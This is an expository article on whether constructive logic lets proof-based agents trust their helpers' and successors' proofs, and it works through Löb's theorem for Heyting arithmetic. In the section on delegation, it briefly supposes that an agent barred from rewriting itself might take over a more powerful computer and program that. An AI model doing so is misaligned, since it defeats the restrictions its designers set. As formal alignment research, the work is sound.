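# Constructive and intuitionistic logic as a foundation for self-trusting agents

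## Agents that act on proofs, and the constructive proposal

Intuitionistic logic is classical logic without the law of excluded middle, the principle that for every statement A, either A or not A holds. It is the logic of constructive mathematics, where a proof that something exists has to show how to find it. The Dutch mathematician L.E.J. Brouwer began the tradition in 1907. A century later it came up in a problem about artificial agents. The problem is whether an agent that acts only when it has proved a sentence permitting the action can rely on a proof it has not gone through itself, because an assistant found it or a successor will find it later. Löb's theorem is an obstacle for agents that reason in classical arithmetic, which raises the question of whether the obstacle comes from classical logic.

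Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. ("Tiling" refers to an agent that approves a successor built on its own pattern, which approves another, and so on.) *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still counts the problem as one of two formal obstacles to recursive self-improvement, and *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites the same line of research on how an agent can reason about its successors. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport instead study agents that maximize expected utility, partly because Löb's theorem had caused the proof-based version so much trouble. This change of approach doesn't resolve the logical question for agents whose standard of evidence is formal proof.

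### Formal theories and coded proofs

A formal theory has a precise language, a set of axioms that a computer can recognize, and rules for deriving sentences from other sentences. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. The last sentence is a theorem. Checking a proof takes no insight, since a program can do it one sentence at a time.

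The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it.

PA is about numbers, but it can express facts about proofs because a proof is a finite string of symbols, and we can assign a number to every such string. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes the construction, which goes back to Kurt Gödel. The arithmetical formula Prf(p, A) means that the number p codes a correct proof of the sentence A. We write □A for "A is provable", which abbreviates "there is a number p such that Prf(p, A)".

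Given p and A, one can always settle whether Prf(p, A) holds by decoding p and checking the lines. But settling □A by brute force means trying p = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and if A has no proof, the search never stops. The box always means formal provability in the theory under discussion, with a subscript, as in □<sub>PA</sub>, when two theories are involved.

### The agent and what it lacks

In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver gives a compact version of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's set-up. A machine M reasons in a theory S that contains arithmetic. M also has a licensing rule, which specifies the actions M may take once it has proved particular sentences. For example, if A is "the ship will not blow up" and α is building the ship, M may do α once it has proved A.

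M now builds an assistant M′ to prove theorems for it. M′ reasons in the same theory S, and M has established that M′ works correctly. When M′ reports a proof of A, M can conclude □A, which means that A has a proof in S. But the licensing rule requires A itself. To derive A from □A, M needs the conditional □A → A, "if A is provable, then A".

The collection of all such conditionals, one for each sentence A, is the reflection schema for S, which formalizes trust in S. Squark (2014) explains in *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic* that it has to be a schema because no single sentence of arithmetic covers all the cases. "For every sentence, if it is provable then it is true" would need a formula that defines truth for the whole language, and such a formula leads to the liar paradox.

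Consistency is a special case of reflection. When A is 0 = 1, the conditional is equivalent to the claim that S does not prove 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that S cannot prove this claim if S is consistent. Löb's theorem goes further and shows that if S proves □A → A, then S already proves A. M can therefore prove the conditional only when S already proves A, and in that case M does not need it. The Löbian obstacle is that an agent cannot prove the reflection schema for its own theory, or for a successor that uses the same theory.

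### Four demands for trust

Weaver distinguishes four situations in which M intuitively should be able to act but cannot. They differ in how much they require, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

*Naturalistic trust* is the case just described, in which M should act on a helper's report that A was proved. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, Weaver describes it from the builder's side. He has an idea for proving that his ship is safe, but the details are tedious, so he writes a program to fill them in and check them. The program succeeds, which gives him good reason to believe that a safety proof exists. He still has to read the whole proof himself, even though he can predict that it will show the ship is safe.

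In *reflective trust*, M relies on its own proof, without a helper. M has a short proof that a certain algorithm would print a proof of A, but the printout would be astronomically long. M should be able to act on the short proof of □A without running the algorithm.

A change to the licensing rule resolves both cases. Under the new rule, M accepts □A as a permit for whatever A permits. M still cannot infer A from □A, so the rule does not conflict with Löb's theorem, but M no longer needs that inference to build the ship. Weaver includes two other demands because this change does not meet them.

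*Reflectively coherent trust* concerns general statements. Suppose the permit has the form "for all n, A(n)", such as that the ship survives each of infinitely many possible loads, and M has proved that every instance is provable (∀n □A(n)). M should then be able to act as if it had proved ∀n A(n). The wider licensing rule accepts □∀n A(n), which means that one proof covers all cases, but M has shown only that each case has a proof.

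Weaver shows that no consistent S can always allow the step from ∀n □A(n) to ∀n A(n). Let A(g) be "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S". One can argue inside S as follows. If g does not code such a proof, a finite computation confirms this, so S proves A(g). If g does code such a proof, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g). A(g) is provable in both cases, so S proves ∀g □A(g). With the extra step, S would also prove ∀g A(g), which states its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent S cannot prove this. It remains open whether M can treat ∀n □A(n) as permission to act without inferring ∀n A(n).

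*Disjunctive trust* requires that M be able to act on "A, or A is provable". In Weaver's spaceship version, M shows that the ship is safe (A) if the Riemann hypothesis, which was open when he gave the example, is true, and that a safety proof exists (□A) if it is false. Either way the ship should fly. But M has proved only A ∨ □A, not A or □A individually, and the wider rule does not let M act on that disjunction. M cannot derive A from it either, because A ∨ □A implies A only if □A implies A.

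A licensing rule can be useful, but it needs its own justification. A blunter rule would have the agent delete every box from a proved sentence and act if the result permits the action. Weaver gives a counterexample to this rule. PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1", but deleting the boxes gives "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

### Delegation

In all four cases M itself acts, and someone else supplies at most a theorem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had the harder goal of getting M to approve a successor M′ that will act on its own proofs, which M has not seen and cannot foresee.

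M can read the design of M′ and prove that, for every action a, if M′ takes a, then □(a achieves the goal). M wants to prove that, for every action a, if M′ takes a, then a achieves the goal. Getting from the first statement to the second again requires the reflection schema, now for all of the successor's possible conclusions at once. With naturalistic trust, M could avoid the schema by fetching the proof and reading it, though this was laborious. Here M cannot do that, because M′ has not found the proof yet. M could in principle work out each of the successor's moves ahead of time, but then it would gain little by building M′.

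Self-modification raises the same problem with one machine instead of two. An agent that rewrites its own reasoning aims to verify beforehand that whatever it proves afterwards will be true. It cannot prove this even for its current reasoning.

Weaver mentions a fallback in which M′ may not act and can only report theorems, which turns delegation back into naturalistic trust. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean putting part of its source code off limits. This is a serious drawback, since the purpose was to have a successor that acts. Squark objects to special permissions for self-modification for a different reason. Instead of rewriting itself, an agent might take over a more powerful computer and program that. The two cases are logically the same, but a rule written for "self-modification" would not apply to the second, and the agent would face its original problem again.

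### Logic without excluded middle

Classical logic explains "or", "if" and "not" in terms of truth. The intuitionistic explanation uses proof, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Intuitionistic Logic* (2008) gives it clause by clause:

- A proof of "A and B" is a proof of A together with a proof of B.
- A proof of "A or B" is a proof of A or a proof of B, and one can tell which.
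- A proof of "if A, then B" is a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
- A proof of "not A" is a method that would turn any proof of A into a contradiction.
- A proof of "for all x, A(x)" is a method that yields a proof of A(d) for each object d in the range of x.
- A proof of "there exists an x with A(x)" is a particular object d together with a proof of A(d).

The clause for "exists" excludes some proofs that classical mathematicians accept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* gives a well-known example, a proof that there are irrational numbers a and b with a<sup>b</sup> rational. If √2<sup>√2</sup> is rational, take a = b = √2. If it is irrational, take a = √2<sup>√2</sup> and b = √2, so that a<sup>b</sup> = 2. This proves that a suitable pair exists but doesn't determine which of the two pairs it is. A constructive proof gives a specific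 pair, such as a = √2 and b = log<sub>2</sub> 9, for which a<sup>b</sup> = 3.

Constructivists locate the faulty step in "it is rational or it is not". On the proof reading, anyone who asserts "A or not A" for every A claims to have a general method for proving or refuting any statement, and nobody has such a method. Brouwer regarded excluded middle as the assumption that every mathematical problem has a solution, and he saw no grounds for it.

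The law of excluded middle can hold constructively for particular statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic* uses the example of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. We can settle whether a given number y begins such a pair by trying divisors, so "y begins a twin pair, or it does not" holds constructively. Checking whether some pair lies beyond a given x involves an unbounded search, so we can assert that disjunction only if we have a method for deciding it. A proof that there are infinitely many twin primes would supply a method, but only for this question. A statement A is decidable in a theory if the theory proves "A or not A".

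"If not not A, then A" also fails as a general law in intuitionistic logic. A proof of "not not A" shows that any refutation of A would lead to a contradiction, but it need not provide a way to construct a proof of A. This principle and excluded middle are equivalent as general laws. To derive excluded middle from it, suppose "A or not A" led to a contradiction. Then A on its own would lead to one, which establishes "not A". But "not A" gives "A or not A", which leads to a contradiction by the supposition. This is an intuitionistic proof of "not not (A or not A)", and cancelling the double negation gives "A or not A".

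Heyting arithmetic (HA) is the constructive counterpart of PA. It has the same language and the same axioms about numbers, including induction, but a different logic. Adding excluded middle to HA gives PA, so PA proves everything HA proves. HA still proves excluded middle for statements that a bounded computation can decide, such as "Prf(p, A) or not Prf(p, A)". It does not prove excluded middle in general for □A, which contains an unbounded "exists".

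### Why a constructive theory might help

HA has the disjunction property and the existence property, both of which PA lacks. The disjunction property means that if HA proves "A or B", where A and B have no free variables, then it proves A or it proves B. The existence property means that if HA proves that some number satisfies a certain condition, then it proves that a specific number satisfies it.

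The existence property applies to provability because □A is an existence claim, "some p codes a proof of A". If HA proves □<sub>HA</sub>A, there must be a specific p for which HA proves Prf(p, A), and decoding p gives a proof of A. M's problem was that □A is worth less to it than A, and for a constructive M that difference seems to disappear.

Reading "if" in terms of proofs makes the idea even more tempting. A constructive proof of □A → A is a method that takes any p coding a proof of A and returns a proof of A. Decoding p appears to do this, so the reflection schema seems to need hardly any argument.

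The decoding method is weak because it uses "proof" in two senses. In the clauses above, a proof is an argument that justifies its conclusion, whereas in □A it is a derivation in one particular formal theory. Weaver distinguishes these senses sharply, but the decoding method depends on conflating them. To pass from a derivation to a justification, one must already accept that derivations in HA justify their last lines, which is the reflection schema again.

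People who work on the problem have discussed this hope, but only briefly. Under Squark's post, a reader asked whether Löb's theorem holds in intuitionistic logic. Squark wrongly guessed that it does not, but also doubted that a constructive agent would gain much. If a proof that a proof exists "has to display an actual proof", then an agent reasoning about its successor would have to display the proofs the successor will find, which it cannot do. So constructive logic might close the gap between □A and A for each proof the agent already has, but leave delegation as hard as before.

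The four demands also fare differently from one another. Disjunctive trust looks better in HA. Weaver's spaceship example derives its disjunction from "the Riemann hypothesis is true or it is false", which HA does not automatically prove. If a constructive M proved A ∨ □A another way, the disjunction property would guarantee a proof of A or a proof of □A, and the wider licensing rule accepts both. Reflectively coherent trust does no better in HA than in PA. The argument against it splits cases only on whether a given number codes a proof of 0 = 1, which HA can decide. HA, if consistent, also cannot prove its own consistency, and the same is true of PA.

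### Dissolve or relocate

A claim that a system "gets around" Löb's theorem can mean very different things, so it needs a test. The obstacle dissolves if the agent meets the demand in the same theory without new assumptions. The obstacle relocates if the difficulty returns as an extra axiom, a licensing rule, or a claim of correctness that the agent cannot prove.

The simplest way to relocate the problem is to assume what one cannot prove. Another commenter asked Squark why the agent can't just assume that it is sane, since that seems to work well enough for people. One can add the reflection schema for PA to PA as new axioms, but the result is a stronger theory with new proofs, and the added axioms assert only the soundness of proofs in PA. Squark describes the same regress using inference rules instead of axioms, where each repair creates a new system with a new notion of proof that needs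 its own repair. An axiom asserting the soundness of the enlarged theory itself would be worse, because by Löb's theorem that theory would then prove every sentence.

*Working through a small tiling result*, a blog post from 2025, is a subtler case. A bot has to accept chocolate and must accept only successors that it can prove good, where a good bot takes the chocolate and starts no chain of successors that ends in refusal. The bot cannot prove that it is good itself, by Löb's theorem. The post then changes the definition so that a bot is good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good. The bot can now accept its own copy almost trivially, because it is built to accept only provably good successors. The result is correct and may be useful, but it moves the difficulty into the definition of "good" and gives the bot no new reason to trust its theory's proofs.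 The bot still rejects a successor that relies on a proof that a safety proof exists instead of the safety proof itself.

Relocation need not be a failure, because an agent's designers may be happy to accept a licensing rule that they understand and can defend. Much of the interest is in how reasonable the new assumption is.

Several kinds of formal result bear on the constructive proposal, and they carry different weight. The most direct comes from checking whether the derivation of Löb's theorem uses excluded middle. This decides whether the obstacle exists for HA, but it does not tell an agent what it can do instead. Translations, which turn each classical theorem into an intuitionistic one, measure how much safer HA is than PA. But they rewrite "or" and "exists" in terms of "not", "and" and "for all", so they leave out the constructive meanings of "or" and "exists" that raised hopes for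 the proposal. Realizability keeps those meanings by attaching a program to each constructive theorem, and running the program gives the promised number or decision. Someone still has to prove that the programs are correct, and the theory in which they prove it matters a good deal.

A complete axiomatization lists every general law about □ that a theory can prove. It is the best evidence for a negative answer, because if a law is missing from the list, no argument inside the theory can prove it. A purpose-built system instead adds a principle, such as "if A, then A is provable", or a new predicate, such as the one Weaver proposes for rational justification, and comes with a proof that the result is consistent. That proof does not show that the system's theorems are true, which is what M wanted to know.

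In type theory, proofs are programs, so self-trust becomes a question about programming languages. According to nLab's *Löb's theorem*, a total language (one in which every program halts) cannot contain an interpreter for itself if it validates the theorem. Computers can check proofs in this area line by line, which removes doubt about the argument but not about the choice of assumptions. The last results are explicit constructions of successor chains, in which each agent provably has grounds to activate the next. Only these results test delegation itself, and what they establish depends on what each agent must accept before it hands over control.

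## Löb's theorem holds without excluded middle

Löb's theorem holds for HA as it does for PA, although Squark guessed that it fails in intuitionistic logic. The proof needs three facts about provability, one self-referential sentence and a few rules for "if", and HA has all of these.

### Three facts about provability

The three facts are the derivability conditions. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave the first version, and Martin Löb gave them their present form in 1955. *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (2018) states them for a theory T, where A and B are any sentences:

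- *Necessitation*: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- *Distribution*: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- *Internal necessitation*: T proves □A → □□A.

Distribution lets an agent M combine its helpers' results. If one helper reports a proof of A → B and another reports a proof of A, M can conclude, without reading either proof, that B is provable. Internal necessitation is necessitation stated as a sentence that T itself proves.

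HA satisfies necessitation because checking a proof is a finite computation. If HA proves A, some number p codes the proof. HA can reproduce the check step by step, so it proves Prf(p, A) and therefore proves that some number codes a proof of A.

The other two conditions take more work, because HA has to prove something about all proofs at once. Dowek (2023), in *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, explains this using a simple proof checker that treats a proof as a tree. At each step the checker verifies one inference and replaces the proof with the smaller proofs that the inference rests on, until only a verdict remains. If it accepts a proof of A → B after n steps and a proof of A after m steps, then it accepts the proof of B formed by joining them after n + m + 2 steps. Dowek proves this by induction on the number of steps. Arithmetic has induction among its axioms, so the argument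 becomes a formal proof of distribution. For internal necessitation, one shows how to build a proof of □A from a proof of A, one inference at a time, and then formalizes that argument in the theory too.

Dowek writes about PA and its extensions, but the argument does not depend on excluded middle. It splits into cases only on questions a computation can settle, such as whether a line follows by a given rule. The proof checker for HA is also the same as the one for PA, except that its list of permitted axioms omits excluded middle.

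Induction matters much more than excluded middle. Dowek notes that Robinson arithmetic, which is roughly PA without induction, seems too weak to prove distribution and internal necessitation, even though its logic is classical.

### The self-referential sentence

The proof's remaining requirement is the diagonal lemma. For any formula C(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence G such that the theory proves G ↔ C(⌜G⌝), where ⌜G⌝ is the code number of G.

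The construction of G uses a program that takes the code of a formula and a number n, puts n in place of the formula's free variable, and returns the code of the resulting sentence. Let E(w) be the formula "putting w into the formula with code w gives a sentence whose code satisfies C". Let e be the code of E, and let G be the sentence E(e). Then G is the claim that putting e into the formula with code e gives a sentence whose code satisfies C. The formula with code e is E, and putting e into E gives G. HA can do this calculation, so it proves that G is equivalent to C(⌜G⌝).

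If C(x) is "x is not provable", the result is Gödel's sentence G, with G ↔ ¬□G. If C(x) is "x is provable", the result is a sentence H with H ↔ □H. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether H is provable, and Löb found his theorem while answering that question. Löb's proof takes C(x) to be "if x is provable, then A", which gives a sentence L with L ↔ (□L → A).

### The proof, line by line

Löb's theorem states that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. Assume that T proves □A → A. Then T proves each of these sentences:

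| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → A) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | L → (□L → A) | left-to-right half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → A)) | necessitation, from line 2 |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → A) | distribution, from line 3 |
| 5 | □(□L → A) → (□□L → □A) | distribution |
| 6 | □L → (□□L → □A) | chaining lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → □□L | internal necessitation |
| 8 | □L → □A | lines 6 and 7, using □L twice |
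| 9 | □A → A | the assumption |
| 10 | □L → A | chaining lines 8 and 9 |
| 11 | L | line 10 and the right-to-left half of line 1 |
| 12 | □L | necessitation, from line 11 |
| 13 | A | lines 10 and 12 |

The proof's only connective is "if", since the "if and only if" on line 1 is a pair of implications. "Chaining" means passing from X → Y and Y → Z to X → Z, which on the constructive reading means applying one method and then the other. Lines 11 and 13 use modus ponens, the rule that X and X → Y give Y. The proof contains no "or" or "not", so it uses neither excluded middle nor double-negation elimination. The box abbreviates an existence claim, but the proof uses □L as a single unit and does not require finding the number that makes it true.

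Let A be "the ship will not blow up", and suppose agent M's theory proves □A → A because M's designers wanted it to trust its own proofs. M can then follow the thirteen-line proof in the table to conclude that the ship is safe. The proof uses no facts about the ship, so it would work even if the ship had a leaking fuel tank.

Löb's theorem also answers Henkin's question. Since H ↔ □H implies □H → H, H is provable in both HA and PA. A theory that meets the three conditions can also formalize the proof of Löb's theorem, and so prove □(□A → A) → □A. A constructive M can therefore prove that its own theory has this limitation.

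### Consistency and "for all"

The second incompleteness theorem for HA follows directly from Löb's theorem. HA's consistency statement, ¬□(0 = 1), abbreviates □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, which is an instance of the reflection schema. If HA proves this instance, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1. So if HA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.

Weaver's counterexample to reflectively coherent trust also works in HA, because its only case split is on a decidable statement. Let N(g) be "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1". If g does code such a proof, then □(0 = 1) holds, and since HA proves 0 = 1 → N(g), necessitation and distribution give □N(g). HA therefore proves ∀g □N(g), but if HA is consistent, it does not prove ∀g N(g).

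This is a little surprising, since the argument seems to supply what a constructive proof of ∀g N(g) requires: a method that turns any g into a derivation of N(g). But if g codes a proof of 0 = 1, the derivation starts from a contradiction in HA and does not justify N(g). To rule that case out, M would already have to know that HA is consistent.

M also cannot fall back on finding a proof of ∀g N(g) in HA, because no such proof exists if HA is consistent. As Weaver points out, the problem here is no longer one of feasibility. Frittaion (2024), in *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic*, studies the effect of repeatedly adding such unprovable statements to HA as axioms, covering consistency and two forms of reflection.

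### Using an assumption twice

Line 8 does depend on a logical rule that one could question. Line 6 leads from □L to □A only with the help of □□L, and line 7 obtains □□L from □L. So the proof uses □L once on line 6 and again on line 7. The rule that allows this is contraction: whatever follows from two copies of an assumption follows from one. Classical and intuitionistic logic both include it, and people rarely notice it, because a fact does not normally wear out with use. (Line 10 also serves twice, on lines 11 and 13. But line 10 is a theorem, and even a logic without contraction lets one prove a theorem again.)

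Curry's paradox also depends on contraction. Take a sentence K equivalent to "if K is true, then A", and suppose that K and "K is true" are interchangeable, so that K ↔ (K → A). Assume K. Then K → A, and using K a second time gives A. So K → A holds without any assumption. But K → A is equivalent to K, so K holds, and therefore A does too. Since A can be any sentence, every sentence is provable. Bimbó (2006), in *Curry-Type Paradoxes*, observes that the paradox needs roughly just contraction and modus ponens. Switching to intuitionistic logic does not block it, because intuitionistic logic keeps both.

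Löb's proof is Curry's argument with boxes added. In Curry's argument, K and "K is true" each imply the other. In Löb's, a proof of L gives □L, but □L does not give L. The assumption on line 9 supplies the missing direction for one sentence, A. This is why Curry's argument proves every sentence, while Löb's proves only those sentences A for which the theory already proves □A → A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Curry's Paradox* refer readers to a 1978 paper by van Benthem on the relationship between the two arguments.

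Beklemishev and Shamkanov (2016), in *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics*, worked out how much contraction the incompleteness argument needs. They begin with a version of the second theorem for systems that need not have any connectives, not even "if". Such a system needs only a relation "y follows from x" and two operators, for "x is provable" and "x is refutable". Their self-referential sentence p is equivalent to "p is refutable". From p it follows both that p is refutable and that p is provable, which together imply that the system is inconsistent. This argument uses p twice. When the language includes "if", the same argument requires contraction, but only for sentences that begin with a box.

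They then built a system without contraction. It satisfies the derivability conditions and has many self-referential sentences, yet Löb's theorem fails in it and Henkin's sentence H is not provable. The underlying logic is a fragment of classical logic in which double negations still cancel. Löb's theorem does hold in HA, which keeps contraction but drops double-negation cancellation, so excluded middle seems unlikely to be what makes the theorem hold.

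### Life without contraction

An agent designer might then consider giving up contraction instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* describes restricting contraction as one of the standard proposals for dealing with the paradox. According to *Non-contractive logics, Paradoxes, and Multiplicative Quantifiers* (2022), a logic without contraction can include the naive rules for truth and for membership in a class, and the usual technique for showing such a logic consistent still works. M could then have a truth predicate for its own language, which it previously lacked and needed to express trust in its theory as a single sentence.

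These gains are easily lost. Beklemishev and Shamkanov recall Vyacheslav Grishin's proof that a set theory with unrestricted set formation is consistent without contraction. Grishin also found that the theory can prove contraction once it includes the axiom of extensionality, by which sets with the same members are equal. Contraction is also not always harmful. Linear logic keeps track of how often one uses an assumption, and *Peano Arithmetic and μMALL* (2023) mentions variants of it with self-referential definitions that become inconsistent when contraction is added. The paper's own system uses a more restricted kind of definition and remains consistent with contraction.

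The prospects for arithmetic look poor so far. Beklemishev and Shamkanov call their own example a toy. It contains no arithmetic and does not prove its own consistency, so M could not yet do anything useful with it. Shamkanov also considered a version of PA over a logic without contraction, but contraction still holds there for sentences that begin with a box, which is enough to restore the second incompleteness theorem. In 2016 the two knew of no convincing mathematical theory that escapes the theorem by having a weak logic.

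A theory without contraction also loses part of induction. *Information Propagation and Contraction in Functional Interpretations* (2026) sets out an "affine" arithmetic, in which one may ignore an assumption but not reuse it. Its induction rule applies only when the starting case and the step from n to n + 1 depend on no further assumptions. The usual rule allows such assumptions, but it relies on something like contraction, since reaching the case n = 1000 takes a thousand uses of the step. Suppose M assumes that a valve works and wants to show that the pressure stays within bounds after every hour. The step for each hour uses the valve assumption again. In the affine theory, M could not run this induction unless it had first proved, without further assumptions, that the valve works. For an agent that plans ahead, losing this kind of induction is probably worse than losing excluded middle.

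### Machine-checked proofs

Several groups have checked these arguments with proof assistants, which are programs that verify formal proofs line by line. In one of these, Isabelle, the theory *Loeb* derives Löb's theorem from existing proofs of Gödel's theorems by replacing "not" with "implies φ" throughout. This works because those proofs use "not A" only to mean "A implies a falsehood".

In the Isabelle theory *Loebs_Theorem* (2024), Janis Bailitis proves Löb's theorem for a theory of hereditarily finite sets (finite sets whose members are finite sets, and so on down). Lawrence Paulson had already defined a provability predicate for this theory. The steps closely match the table above. A lemma named S′, which gives α → γ from α → (β → γ) and α → β, corresponds to line 8. Paulson's theory is classical, so this is not a check of HA itself, but the steps from the derivability conditions to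 Löb's theorem are all intuitionistically valid.

The hard part of such projects is proving the derivability conditions for an actual provability predicate. In *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025) tried to shorten this work by taking as an axiom Church's thesis, a constructive principle which states that every function from numbers to numbers is computable. In their version, each function is described by an arithmetical formula, and the theory can prove the function's value for each input. The axiom makes the diagonal lemma easy to prove and yields a formula Pr such that PA proves A exactly when PA proves Pr(A). With these, they proved Gödel's first incompleteness theorem without constructing Pr by hand.

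The shortcut is not enough to prove Löb's theorem. Church's thesis guarantees that Pr gives the right answer for each sentence separately, which makes it an "external" provability predicate. Löb's theorem needs an "internal" one, for which the theory also proves the general implications in distribution and internal necessitation, and Church's thesis does not establish that it can. No proof could derive Löb's theorem from external provability alone, because, as Bailitis and colleagues note, earlier logicians had found an external predicate for which the second incompleteness theorem is false. Bailitis and colleagues therefore checked the abstract argument from the derivability conditions to Löb's theorem in the Rocq proof assistant, using only constructive reasoning. They also defined a candidate predicate for an extension of PA with built-in operations on lists. They proved necessitation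 and distribution for it and left internal necessitation for future work.

In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) used the proof assistant Lean to verify all three conditions within arithmetic and prove the second incompleteness theorem, for theories that may have much less induction than PA. Earlier projects had assumed some of the necessary facts as axioms or had worked with sets instead of numbers. To avoid enormous formal derivations, Saitou and Noguchi reasoned about models of the theory and relied on the completeness theorem for classical logic. This part does not carry over to HA as it stands. Their proof of Löb's theorem from the conditions is separate and uses no models.

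They also checked an example that goes back to J. Barkley Rosser. Suppose we count a proof of A only if no smaller number codes a proof of "not A". In a consistent theory, the same sentences have proofs as before, but the theory can prove that 0 = 1 has no proof in the new sense. An agent could use this predicate to prove its own "consistency", but then distribution or internal necessitation must fail. M either couldn't combine two helpers' reports or couldn't conclude from a report that its content is provably provable.

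### Any theory with these ingredients

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, applies the same analysis to logics of knowledge and belief, where the box means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". He lists four ingredients for Löb's theorem: the self-referential sentence, necessitation, distribution and internal necessitation. Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge has the last three, along with an axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. If the agent can also form sentences such as "if I know this sentence, then 1 + 1 = 2", it can derive that it knows everything. To avoid this, Ahrenbach weakens the axioms about knowledge and belief.

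Contraction also belongs on the list, since Ahrenbach's logics assume it, but excluded middle does not. HA has all five ingredients, and so does every consistent extension of HA whose axioms a program can recognize, because the extension has its own box with the same properties. Adding constructive principles to HA therefore does not avoid Löb's theorem, and neither do any other laws that HA can prove about its own provability.

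## Trusting one proof in hand and trusting every proof

Löb's theorem limits what HA can conclude from □A, but not what it can conclude from a particular proof of A. In the 2014 exchange on the forum LessWrong, the attraction of intuitionistic logic was that a proof of □A would have to contain a proof of A, so an agent would only ever deal with particular proofs. An agent can trust a particular proof without difficulty, but it can do so using PA as well as HA. The difficulty is in trusting proofs that nobody has found yet.

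### One number at a time

For any sentence A and any particular number p, HA proves Prf(p, A) → A. If p codes a proof of A, then HA proves A, and the implication follows. If p does not code a proof of A, a finite computation confirms this, so HA proves ¬Prf(p, A), and the implication follows because a false premise implies anything. Sergei Artemov's *Provability of Consistency* (2026) calls this principle explicit reflection. Gödel suggested it in a lecture in 1938, and Artemov and Strassen proved it for PA in 1992.

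HA also proves that it can do this for every p. It can decide whether p codes a proof of A, so it goes through the same two cases and concludes ∀p □(Prf(p, A) → A). Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) traces this result to Solomon Feferman and states it for all sentences A at once.

| Sentence | Does HA prove it? |
|---|---|
| Prf(p, A) → A, for a particular p | Yes, whichever p one picks |
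| ∀p □(Prf(p, A) → A) | Yes |
| ∀p (Prf(p, A) → A) | Only if HA proves A |

The last row is the reflection schema again. Since p does not occur in A, "for every p, if p codes a proof of A, then A" is equivalent, even in intuitionistic logic, to "if some p codes a proof of A, then A", which is □A → A. By Löb's theorem, HA proves □A → A only when it proves A.

When A is 0 = 1, the second and third rows give Weaver's counterexample to reflectively coherent trust. So the gap between trusting one proof and trusting every proof is a case of the gap between "every instance is provable" and "every instance holds", and neither gap involves excluded middle.

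### What the helper hands over

Suppose M's helper M′ has proved A and sends M the number p that codes the proof. M computes that Prf(p, A) holds, applies explicit reflection and concludes A. This saves M no work, because when p codes a proof of A, HA's derivation of Prf(p, A) → A contains that proof, and M still has to go through it line by line.

If M′ reports only that it found a proof of A, M knows just □A. M could search for the proof, but the report gives no useful limit on how long this would take.

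Reflective trust has a similar problem. Gadsby notes that explicit reflection also covers proofs specified by a program. But the argument requires running the program first to find out which number it outputs, which is the computation M was meant to avoid.

Naming the proof does help with second-hand reports. Suppose a helper has proved that the number r codes a proof of A, and M learns only that Prf(r, A) is provable. Gadsby shows that the theory can then derive □A, because it already proves □(Prf(r, A) → A). If the helper had proved only □A, M would know □□A. To derive □A from that, M would need an instance of the reflection schema, which it generally cannot prove.

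A classical M can also accept results from its helper M′ without seeing the proofs, if it knows in advance that M′ uses only a fixed finite list of PA's axioms. PA has infinitely many axioms, because it has an induction axiom for each formula, but Gadsby recalls that PA proves reflection, □<sub>W</sub>A → A, for every finite part W of them. Löb's theorem allows this because □<sub>W</sub> refers to provability in a weaker theory than M's own.

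### The Logic of Proofs

Artemov's Logic of Proofs makes explicit proofs part of the language. It grew out of an attempt to explain what intuitionistic logic is about. In 1933 Gödel translated intuitionistic logic into the classical modal logic S4, reading its box as "provable". A formula is a theorem of intuitionistic logic exactly when its translation is a theorem of S4. S4 shares the distribution law and □A → □□A with formal provability, but it also has □A → A.

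The S4 box cannot mean provability in PA or HA. S4 allows a box in front of any theorem, so it proves □(□(0 = 1) → 0 = 1), which would mean the theory proves its own consistency. Gödel's translation therefore left open what kind of provability the box stood for.

The Logic of Proofs replaces the box with terms that stand for proofs, and t:A means "t is a proof of A". There are variables for unspecified proofs and constants for proofs of axioms. Three operations build further terms:

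- *Application*: if s is a proof of A → B and t is a proof of A, then s·t is a proof of B.
- *Proof checking*: if t is a proof of A, then !t is a proof of t:A.
- *Sum*: s + t is a proof of everything that s proves and everything that t proves.

Application is the explicit version of distribution, and proof checking is the explicit version of internal necessitation. The logic also has the axiom t:A → A. Artemov showed that replacing the boxes in any theorem of S4 with suitable terms gives a theorem of the Logic of Proofs, and that replacing the terms with boxes turns any theorem of the Logic of Proofs into a theorem of S4. When the terms stand for proofs in PA, t:A → A becomes explicit reflection, which PA can prove. This gives intuitionistic logic an interpretation based on proofs without requiring PA to prove the reflection schema.

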